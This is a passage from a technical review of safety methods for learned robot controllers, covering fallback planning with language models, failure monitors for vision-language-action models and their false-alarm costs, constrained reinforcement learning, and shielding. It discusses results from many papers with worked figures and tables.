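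In 500 simulated flights, AESOP reached the chosen place every time. A controller that kept several recovery plans but ignored the waiting time did so in 23% of flights, and one that started planning after the model's answer did so in 15%. AESOP's 100% follows from its design, provided the answer arrives in time, which in the simulation meant within 1.5 seconds. On the team's real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4 took 18.9. The paper does not resolve what the drone should do if the answer is late.

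The result also doesn't show whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models may judge better, but the drone would still have to keep its recovery options available while they reason.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) moved the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal flight, their system, FORTRESS, queries a vision-language model for possible landing places and a language model for likely dangers, such as fire or people nearby. Each query takes 4 to 16 seconds, and the drone stores the answers. After an alarm, the drone needs 0.01 seconds to check a place for these dangers and about 1.3 seconds to plan a path. If it finds no safe path, it tries another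 landing place. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't ensure in advance that a safe path will exist. It also treats the danger zones as fixed, so it may misjudge moving hazards.

### How often a robot can still recover

Engineers can rarely compute a recovery set for a robot arm, so researchers have to measure whether a response works. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for a vision-language-action model that commits to 50 actions at a time. Their monitor predicts the images the camera should record as the robot carries out these actions, and raises an alarm if the actual images differ too much. The model then replaces the remaining actions. This takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot carries out three more of the old ones.

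The monitor gave a timely warning of 78% of failures, with false alarms in about 5% of successful runs. But when it intervened, the new actions turned a failure into a success in only 17% of cases, and a success into a failure in 3%. Liu and colleagues note that even a correct warning can't save a run if too few actions remain or the model can't produce better ones.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of recovery changes during a run. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the robot from these checkpoints 128,340 times. In some restarts, the model simply continued. In others, the robot first followed a fixed recovery script. It paused, in some cases lowered the gripper and let go,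 and then pulled back before the model took over again. Small random changes to the movements made the restarts differ.

They called a checkpoint recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one such checkpoint.

| | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
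| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the main test, at least one of the two responses would have worked in 34 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures. No alarm could have prevented the other 32 with these responses, though a better recovery script might save some of them. The script tested moved the last recoverable checkpoint from around step 44 to around step 64 of 220. But it reduced the number of recoverable runs for the weakened models, where continuing often succeeded.

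When the model simply continued, each monitor in the study raised its alarm too late, after the last recoverable checkpoint, in more than half of the failures that had such a checkpoint. An alarm at a random moment also came too late in about 73% of these failures with OpenVLA-OFT, so the result doesn't prove that the monitors are badly timed.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Another response is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. Stopping a run that would have failed saves the time left in it. Stopping one that would have succeeded wastes a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate f* at which the two effects cancel out:

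f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (1 + C − c·(T_s − t_fa))

Costs are in units of one reset. In the first factor, p is the share of runs that fail. The numerator is the average saving per failure, where d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, c is the cost of one time step, T_f is the length of a failed run and t_d is the time of the alarm. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm, which is one reset plus the expected cost C of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the cost of the steps that the alarm cut off. Here t_fa is the time of the false alarm, and T_s is when the run would have succeeded.

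The paper's figures for OpenVLA-OFT show how this works for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. A typical successful run takes 97 steps and is equivalent to a tenth of a reset, so c is about 0.001. In 1,000 attempts, 137 fail, and the monitor detects 88% of these, or about 121. It detects them at step 133 on average, which saves 87 of the 220 steps, or 0.09 resets per detected failure and 10.8 resets in total. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of 1 + 0.30 − 0.06 = 1.24 resets, so 8.7 false alarms would cancel the saving. That is 1.0% of the 863 successful attempts.

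The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and using it took 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. Engineers often set monitors to a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is too high under this cost model.

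None of the monitors in the study, including versions of SAFE, was shown to lower the cost in the two main tests, although most scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing. Running the recovery script instead of resetting cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not clearly lower the cost overall. The SAFE versions lowered the cost in three of six tests with weakened models. More false alarms are acceptable when a robot fails more often, because more of its alarms are correct.

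This calculation counts only time and resets. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, and none damaged anything. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent that damage, the same calculation would give the simple monitor a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate of about 11%. Its actual rate is 7.25%, so it would be worth using. We can therefore conclude little from the study about monitors that guard against injuries or crashes, but its method would apply to them if engineers could put a number on the harm.

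*ForkCast* (2026) chooses between continuing and repairing without setting an alarm threshold. It predicts how far the task will progress if the robot continues and if it carries out each available repair, then compares these predictions. Inaccurate predictions can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

### When a monitor becomes a safety filter

Like a safety filter, fallback-safe control has a fallback controller, a monitor and a rule for switching to the fallback. During normal operation, it also allows only actions that keep the escape plan feasible, and this restriction makes the alarm useful. Unlike most filters, it relies on the network until the monitor raises an alarm, so its guarantee is only as strong as the bound on missed faults.

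The TaxiNet fallback that Chakraborty and colleagues tested lacks this restriction, so the alarm may come too late for slowing the aircraft to help. A monitor that calls a person or resets a robot may also raise the alarm too late. It can reduce failures, but it is a safety filter only if someone shows that the response will still work whenever the alarm comes.

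## What does a safety constraint during reinforcement learning guarantee?

A safety constraint in reinforcement learning limits the average harm a controller does. It doesn't limit the harm in any single run, and it normally applies only to the finished controller, not during training. When the controller is a deep network, even the average may exceed the limit after training, so engineers have to measure it. Constrained training has nevertheless produced robot controllers that cause far fewer collisions than those trained without the constraint and complete at least as many tasks.

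In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller's network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. A robot might receive a small reward for moving closer to a cup and a large one for picking it up.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost. A typical cost is 1 for each step in which the robot touches an obstacle and 0 for every other step. With r_t for the reward and c_t for the cost at step t, the problem is

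maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where each sum runs over one episode, i.e. one attempt at the task, E is the average over all possible episodes, and d is the cost budget. (Some versions give later steps less weight.)

### A price on cost

Engineers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every contact, but they would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the robot collides whenever that saves time, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly move. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty automatically. It trains the controller on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ works like a price. After each batch of episodes, it updates the price:

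λ_new = max{0, λ + α(average cost − d)}

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size α is 0.01 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.5. A shortcut gains 20 units of reward but causes 25 steps of contact, which count as a cost of 25. Its net value is at first 20 − 0.5 × 25 = 7.5, so training encourages it. If the first batch has an average cost of 65, the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.9. The shortcut's net value falls to −2.5, so training now discourages it. A second batch with an average cost of 45 raises the multiplier to 1.1, and a third with an average cost of 15 lowers it to 1.0.

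The penalty weight on safety costs can settle above zero only where the average cost equals the allowed limit. So if contact helps with the task, the method pushes the average cost toward that limit. The weight also changes only in response to costs that have already occurred, so it can oscillate around the right level. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) describe a variant that damps these oscillations with a standard feedback controller in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*.

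### What a budget of 25 allows

A budget of 25 is common in research, often with episodes of 1,000 steps. Because the constraint limits the average per episode, a robot that touches obstacles in 25 steps of every episode meets it, and so does one that has 19 clean episodes and then scrapes along a wall for 500 steps of the twentieth (500/20 = 25).

Limiting the average cost also limits how often very bad episodes can occur. If the average cost is at most d, then at most a share d/k of episodes can cost k or more. With a budget of 25, at most 5% of episodes can cost 500 or more, and at most 25% can cost 100 or more. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) interprets the constraint as a bound on the probability of entering a harmful state. For a whole episode, this interpretation works only if the budget is below 1. A budget of 0.01 would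 mean that at least 99% of episodes contain no violation, whereas a budget of 25 allows violations in every episode.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lagrangian methods given a safety budget close to zero often either exceed it or fail to complete the task.

### Harm during training

A controller normally learns which actions are unsafe by trying them. Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict between learning an accurate model of danger, which requires experience of unsafe states, and avoiding every violation, which would require knowing the dangers in advance. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, but on a real robot they can break things. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* names this as a difficulty in applying language-model training methods to robots. A shield can block unsafe actions during training, but it needs prior knowledge of the environment.

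There is also little theory to show that training will succeed. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, solving a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) gives the best controller within the budget. For methods that learn directly from experience, As and colleagues note that proofs typically show only that the controller approaches the budget as training continues indefinitely. Latyshev and colleagues add that stronger guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a controller that already meets the constraint when training begins.

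### What camera images add

A camera shows only part of the scene. An obstacle beside the robot may be out of view, so the best action can depend on earlier images as well as the current one. The controller also has to infer from pixels which situations will incur a cost. During training, a simulator can supply the true cost of each step because it has the position of every object, but this information isn't available in operation.

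Researchers have addressed both problems with latent models that combine past images into one latent state and predict future rewards and costs from it. LAMBDA, the method by As and colleagues, also allows for errors in the model. It samples several plausible versions of its world model, simulates the controller in each one, and trains on the highest predicted reward, which encourages exploration, and the highest predicted cost, which makes the controller cautious.

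The researchers tested LAMBDA on six simulated navigation tasks from the Safety-Gym benchmark, using 64-by-64-pixel images. It was the only method in the comparison to stay within the budget of 25 on all six. For a walking robot, it needed 2 million steps of experience, compared with 100 million for the methods without a world model. But it never learned to push a box to a goal in one of the tasks, which As and colleagues attribute to how little of the scene the robot could see. LAMBDA's average cost per step during training was similar to that of the other methods, and the paper leaves open how to satisfy the constraint while learning.

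*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, which uses a single latent model and a separate network that predicts future cost. Its results were competitive with more complex methods. Hogewind and colleagues criticise LAMBDA as too cautious because it leaves part of the budget unused, when using all of it might earn more reward. Their criticism makes sense if the budget is an acceptable amount of harm, but not if it is just a number that the benchmark supplies.

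SafeDreamer was designed to keep the cost near zero. In one version, the robot simulates many action sequences in its world model at every step, keeps those with a predicted cost below the budget and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If too few sequences qualify, it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. Another version avoids the delay of simulating at every step by using the world model only during training. On five vision tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at a 94.3% lower cost. Zero cost is possible in these tasks because the robots start clear of obstacles and could simply stand still, but earlier methods often failed to reach it even after long training.

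### Fine-tuning a robot model under constraints

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Lagrangian method in simulated homes to fine-tune SPOC, a vision-language-action model trained to imitate demonstrations. The costs covered five kinds of hazard: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have left the camera's view, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. They set the budget at 20% of the cost incurred by the same kind of model when trained for reward alone.

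The table gives the average cost per episode, followed by the success rate.

| Training | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.5 (43.0%) | 10.3 (86.0%) | 14.0 (14.0%) |
| Reward only | 12.4 (82.2%) | 7.1 (91.2%) | 43.4 (60.5%) |
| Fixed penalty for cost | 4.8 (75.0%) | 7.5 (91.8%) | 18.2 (45.0%) |
| SafeVLA | 1.9 (86.5%) | 0.4 (92.8%) | 8.1 (63.7%) |

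Compared with training for reward alone, constrained training reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 84% and slightly raised the success rate in each. The highest cost in any test run fell to a thirty-fifth of its reward-only level, although the constraint doesn't require the worst episodes to improve. On impossible tasks, the robot incurred an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 after reward-only training.

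Still, the robot committed about eight violations per episode when fetching objects. The cost also measures severity poorly. In the reported totals, two steps of collision in a corner count twice as much as knocking a knife off the edge of a table.

The result depended heavily on the training scenes. Training the model in simple single rooms without the special hazards raised its cost in the search task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered its success rate to 64.5%. The researchers also changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test scenes, one at a time and then all together. In all four conditions, the average cost in the search task was between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget of about 2.3. The robot therefore no longer met its constraint, although it was still much safer than after reward-only training.

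Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates. They converted the camera images into estimated object positions before passing them to the controller, so the test doesn't show that safe behaviour learned from simulated images carries over to real ones.

### Training inside a video model

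*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a world model, which generates video of what the camera would see if the robot carried out a sequence of actions. One network estimates from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The robot can learn from predicted collisions without causing new ones. Training these models still requires examples of collisions, so the researchers used 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, and half of those runs included a collision.

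The method generates 16 imagined runs from the same starting image and compares them. Each run's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. The penalty weight on risk starts at 0.2. Each update changes it by 0.05 times the difference between the batch's average risk score and the limit, so an average of 0.6 raises the weight only to 0.22. Since risk scores lie between 0 and 1, one update can raise the weight by at most 0.04 or lower it by at most 0.01.

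Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the initial penalty weight matters. In one task, 38% of runs finished without a collision when the weight started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. The method is meant to spare engineers from choosing a penalty, but here they still have to choose a fairly good initial weight.

The researchers compared several methods, all using the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, on the simulated household tasks that Hu and colleagues had used for the AEGIS filter. They trained with obstacles near the target, then also tested with obstacles in the robot's path. The collision averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual tasks.

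| Method | Near target: no collision | Near target: completed without collision | In path: no collision | In path: completed without collision | Real robot: completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 43.4% | 5 of 50 |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 28.5% | 88.5% | 30.5% | 8 of 50 |
| World model, no constraint (WMPO) | 64.4% | 44.9% | 68.3% | 46.1% | 9 of 50 |
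| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 45.0% | 75.9% | 49.5% | 18 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 53.3% | 73.8% | 49.6% | 35 of 50 |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks safely near the target, but its advantage over SafeVLA disappeared when the obstacles moved to positions it hadn't trained on. The difference was large on the real robot, though the researchers caution that each method had only ten trials per task. They adapted the models with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so training required no collisions on the real robot.

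The figures also show that a policy can satisfy its constraint in training and still collide in tests. At the end of training, the average imagined cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet more than a quarter of the test runs with obstacles near the target included a collision. The constraint applies to predicted contact probabilities in generated video, and *SafeDojo* states that meeting it does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

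### Can a vision-language model warn of a crash?

In many driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, so it gives no direct warning as the car approaches a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether a general vision-language model could provide that warning. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They added a bonus to the reward based on the scores for desirable descriptions, and used the average score for undesirable ones in updating the weight on the cost. The driving controller received numerical measurements rather than images.

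The table shows the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget.

| Simulated task | Lagrangian method | With CLIP signals |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive driving, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive driving, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive driving, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Driving to a goal among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The signals helped in the hard setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest map, but worsened results in the easy one. Some of the improvement may come from the agent driving less, because 28.6% of hard-setting episodes with the signals had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because when Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same configuration, the share of episodes with very high cost differed by 8.2 percentage points.

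There was no evidence that the scores gave advance warning of collisions. In a separate racing task, every score was on average lower in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. The scores had a negligible effect on the penalty weight. Even a perfect warning signal would have been of little use for setting that weight, because the update averages the scores over thousands of steps, which removes the information about when the danger arose. None of the controllers evaluated in the racing task completed any of the seven stages, and a lower cost mostly meant that the car had not travelled as far.

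The table also shows that Lagrangian training does not reliably meet its cost budget. If 31.6% of episodes have a cost above 100, the average cost must be above 31.6, even if all the other episodes have zero cost. By this reasoning, the average exceeded the budget of 25 in four of the six MetaDrive results.

### Changing the controller or checking its actions

Constrained training changes the controller itself and, unlike a safety filter, doesn't check its actions afterwards. The trained controller therefore runs as fast as one trained without the constraint. Engineers don't need equations for the machine's motion, and they need its true state only during training, when a simulator can use it to calculate the cost.

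Learning the task and safety together can also improve task performance. In one SafeDojo test, removing the constraint from training lowered the completion rate from 60% to 40%, because collisions blocked the arm or displaced the objects it needed. A controller trained with the constraint can practise going around an obstacle and then finishing the task. A controller behind a filter gets no such practice, which may be why AEGIS completed only 32% of the tasks with obstacles near the target in the SafeDojo comparison, compared with 52% without the filter, even though it prevented the most collisions. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, which used a different robot model, AEGIS raised the overall completion rate, so adding a filter doesn't always reduce task completion.

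Hu and colleagues object that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary during operation. If the robot meets an obstacle that its training didn't prepare it for, nothing stops it from choosing a dangerous action. The controller also learns to avoid only what the cost signal measures. SafeDojo's labels, for example, record whether the robot touched an obstacle, but not how hard. *ShieldVLA* (2026) also criticises Lagrangian fine-tuning for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious.

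After constrained training, engineers have only an average cost measured in particular test conditions. Unlike a filter's guarantee, this figure doesn't apply to a retrained controller, so they have to measure it again after retraining and whenever they use the controller somewhere new.

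## Can reinforcement learning respect a limit at every step?

Reinforcement learning can respect a limit at every step if a shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. The guarantee comes from the shield rather than the learned controller, so it holds from the first training episode. But it requires a correct model of the dangers and, when the robot relies on a camera, a vision system whose errors stay within known limits. Methods that use a safety check only during training have reduced violations without ruling them out.

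### Computing which actions to block

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out the basic method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and build a coarse finite-state model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move for the agent, and finds every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A filter called a shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set of states.

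The model needs to include only what matters for safety. In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once the agent opens it. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres, so the shield forbids it when the tank contains more than 93 litres. The model can leave out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent learns by trial and error.

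Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the calculation with a delivery drone on a grid. In a simplified version, the drone moves one cell north or east at each step, but a southwest wind may push it diagonally northeast instead. A building fills the bottom three cells of column 5, and all cells above row 3 are free.

The algorithm works backwards from the building. It first marks rows 1 and 2 of column 4, the cells from which the wind can force a collision on the next move, whatever the drone does. From row 3 of that column, the drone can fly north and clear the building even if the wind pushes it. The second pass marks row 1 of column 3, because both moves from there could end in a marked cell. The third pass finds nothing new, so the algorithm stops. The table shows the moves that the shield allows.

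| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | both | both | both | north | building |
| Row 2 | both | both | north | none | building |
| Row 1 | both | north | none | none | building |

In row 1 of column 2, the shield blocks the move east even though the earliest possible collision is three moves away. The shield's calculation is the discrete counterpart of the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation for safety filters.

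A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacing actions works with any learning algorithm, but it can interfere with learning because the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose.

### Allowing a small risk

Planning for the worst case can rule out actions that carry little risk. If the wind diverts the drone on only 5% of moves, flying north from row 2 of column 4 carries a 5% risk of collision. From row 1 of column 3, the same move carries a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, since the wind would have to divert the drone twice. A probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, stays below a chosen limit.

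That assumption weakens the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of failure at each of four steps. The total risk may not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still choose the safe action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

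In their simulations, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. With a worst-case shield, it never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time it took without one. Without a shield, it eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. In another test with 5% wind, shields with a limit of 3% or 5% led to faster learning and a higher final reward than training without a shield. A limit of zero forced the drone to take a long detour and lowered the reward.

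An agent that trains without a shield may also never stop violating safety limits. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

Könighofer and colleagues also list drawbacks. A strict shield may stop the agent from discovering the best behaviour, and seeing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The shield also can't protect against dangers that the model leaves out, or ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

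### When the state comes from a camera

A shield needs the system's current state, which early shielding methods took from the simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, used an object detector instead. Their method, VSRL, trains the detector before reinforcement learning begins, on artificial images made by pasting a picture of each object onto a background. During reinforcement learning, the detector locates the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor checks each proposed action against a rule proved safe with a theorem prover. If the action fails the check, VSRL picks a safe one at random. The controller still receives the whole image, so it can learn about goals and other objects that the detector ignores.

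For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the rule is equivalent to

d − ε > v²/(2B) + (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2)

where d is the measured distance, ε the margin for detector error, v the speed, B the braking deceleration, a the proposed acceleration and T the time between decisions. The first term on the right is the stopping distance. The second covers the distance travelled before the next decision and any extra braking distance that accelerating would cause. For the earlier car at 20 m/s, holding the speed requires the same 27 m as with the predictive filter, plus ε. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires about 27.5 m plus ε.

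Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL in four simple two-dimensional worlds and compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| World | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
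| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle scatters new mess that the agent can earn rewards for clearing. Training for reward alone can therefore encourage crashes, whereas the shield blocks them regardless of the reward.

The proof assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance of its true position. It also assumes a correct model of the motion, a safe start and at least one safe action in every state the agent can reach by safe actions. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, which is fair for flat computer graphics in which each object always looks much the same. On a street, however, nobody can verify the first assumption, a perception contract, for all images. If the detector misses an object, there is no measured position around which to set a safety margin.

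Later shields replace the fixed margin with measured error rates. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield can then restrict the agent to actions that are safe in every state in the set. For example, if the drone may be in column 2 or 3 of row 2, only moving north is safe in both. The paper applies the method to a taxiing aircraft. The chosen probability applies to single observations, so, as with perception contracts, it guarantees little about a whole run.

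In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also use the history of observations. They estimate a range for each error rate from labelled data, then track the state probabilities that fit the observations so far. Every action the shield allows meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps, as long as the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. A change in light could move the true rates outside those ranges.

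If engineers can't write a model of the environment, they can shield the agent with a learned world model, as latent safety filters do. According to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the agent must then visit unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe, unless engineers can train the model beforehand.

### ShieldVLA: a safety critic that only guides training

*ShieldVLA* uses a learned reachability value to train a vision-language-action model, but it doesn't shield the finished controller. A network called the safety critic estimates whether failure is still avoidable after an action, using the same discounted equation as latent safety filters. If the critic's value is above a threshold, training adjusts the controller only to increase the reward. Otherwise, training adjusts it only to increase the critic's value. SafeVLA's Lagrangian method instead gives the safety penalty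 the same weight in every state.

The critic needs a safety score for every image. Vision-language models give inconsistent results when asked to rate an image's safety from 1 to 10, so ShieldVLA uses questions about one hazard at a time. For navigation, the questions cover how far away the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether the two are touching, how much of it is hidden and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The method adds up the weighted answers and calibrates the total using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

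The table compares the two methods on five simulated benchmarks. Success here means reaching the goal without any violation.

| Benchmark | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Wheeled robot | 14.6 | 6.9 | 34% | 54% |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Household fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
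| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 13.4 | 3.5 | 34% | 45% |

The paper reports that ShieldVLA cut the cumulative cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The success figure matches the table, but the costs in the table give an average reduction of 47%, or 55% if one adds up the costs before calculating the reduction. In a separate test on the wheeled robot, the researchers kept the critic but used it as a penalty in every state. The cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, and the success rate fell from 54% to 33%. Separating reward from recovery therefore mainly helped the robot finish its task.

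ShieldVLA also did better than SafeVLA when the researchers changed the colours and lighting. In household navigation, its cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.82 to 3.27. The paper's explanation is that the critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar. But the paper also says that the finished controller runs without the critic, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

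None of this proves that the controller is safe. The discounted equation's convergence guarantee applies to values stored in a table, not to a network trained on limited data. The critic can learn where danger begins only in states that the robot visits, and its labels are estimates. In a check on 160 images from the wheeled robot's task, the best version of the scores had an AUROC of 0.61 on images from before a contact, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Nothing checks the finished controller's actions while it runs. The paper describes its safety claims as empirical, and all its tests were in simulators.

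### Training with the filter on

The main argument for filtering actions during training is that it prevents accidents while the controller is learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that it need not make the final controller worse at its task. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. Such a filter leaves every safe behaviour available, so the best controller in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe controller, as long as the same filter stays on during deployment.

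They tested this with a simulated car. A predictive filter that could always brake to a stop allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some, but fewer than the methods without a filter. Both filtered controllers earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that is too cautious, which may rule out filters with a margin for perception error, because the margin makes them more cautious.

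Training with a filter can also reduce the jerky motion that repeated interventions cause. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, filtered a drone's actions during training, subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction from the reward, and started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The drone learned from fewer trials and flew more smoothly with the filter on. An ablation in *FAITH* (2026) also supports training through the filter, since the controller earned less reward and was slightly less safe when it did not train this way.

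The main objection is that the controller may come to depend on the filter. Suppose the drone on the grid proposes to fly east from row 1 of column 2, and the shield sends it north instead. If the drone then delivers its package, the learning algorithm may credit the reward to the proposal to fly east. This does no harm while the shield is on, but without it the drone flies east into a cell from which it may be unable to avoid the building. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore state that a shield of this kind must stay on after training. Penalising blocked actions helps, but doesn't guarantee that the final controller avoids them.

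*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared controllers for the computer game Snake. After 270,000 training episodes, each controller played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. They all did about equally well with the shield, but without it the controller that had trained unshielded did best, beating even one that had received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The paper suggests that controllers learn less from a penalty for actions that might later lead to a crash than from the crash itself.

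The largest comparison, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), trained 880 controllers and tested them with and without the filter. It concludes that training with a filter always risks making the controller depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some had given the safe methods easier starting states or tuned only those methods. Almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

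A filter designed to prevent one kind of accident can also make another kind more common. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a car trained with an obstacle filter hit the curb more often, in both training and tests, than one trained without it.

Engineers can remove the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the controller begins to experience the consequences of its own mistakes. This reintroduces the violations the shield prevented, so it suits cases where they are merely undesirable.

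The tests without a shield are relevant even to systems that will always have one. A shield that relies on a camera can miss an obstacle, and it then gives no protection against that obstacle. A controller that has learned to avoid obstacles by itself might still steer clear, but one that depends on the shield is less likely to.

### Where safe training and filtering meet

A shielded learner is a safety-filtered system whose controller is still changing, and the same induction proves it safe. Oh and colleagues draw only a technical distinction between shields and safety filters. Shields use a finite model of the environment, while safety filters work directly on the original states, which are often continuous. They also describe the requirement never to fail as a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero.

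The two approaches still need different knowledge. A filter can block the first dangerous action only if it has a way to predict that action's consequences before training starts. Cost-based training only requires a way to recognise failures after they happen, which is often all engineers have for a kitchen robot. ShieldVLA starts from the same limited knowledge and learns a filter's value function during training. Engineers could keep its critic running afterwards as a latent safety filter, but it would still allow some unsafe actions and block some safe ones.

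## How do the guarantees of the four routes compare?

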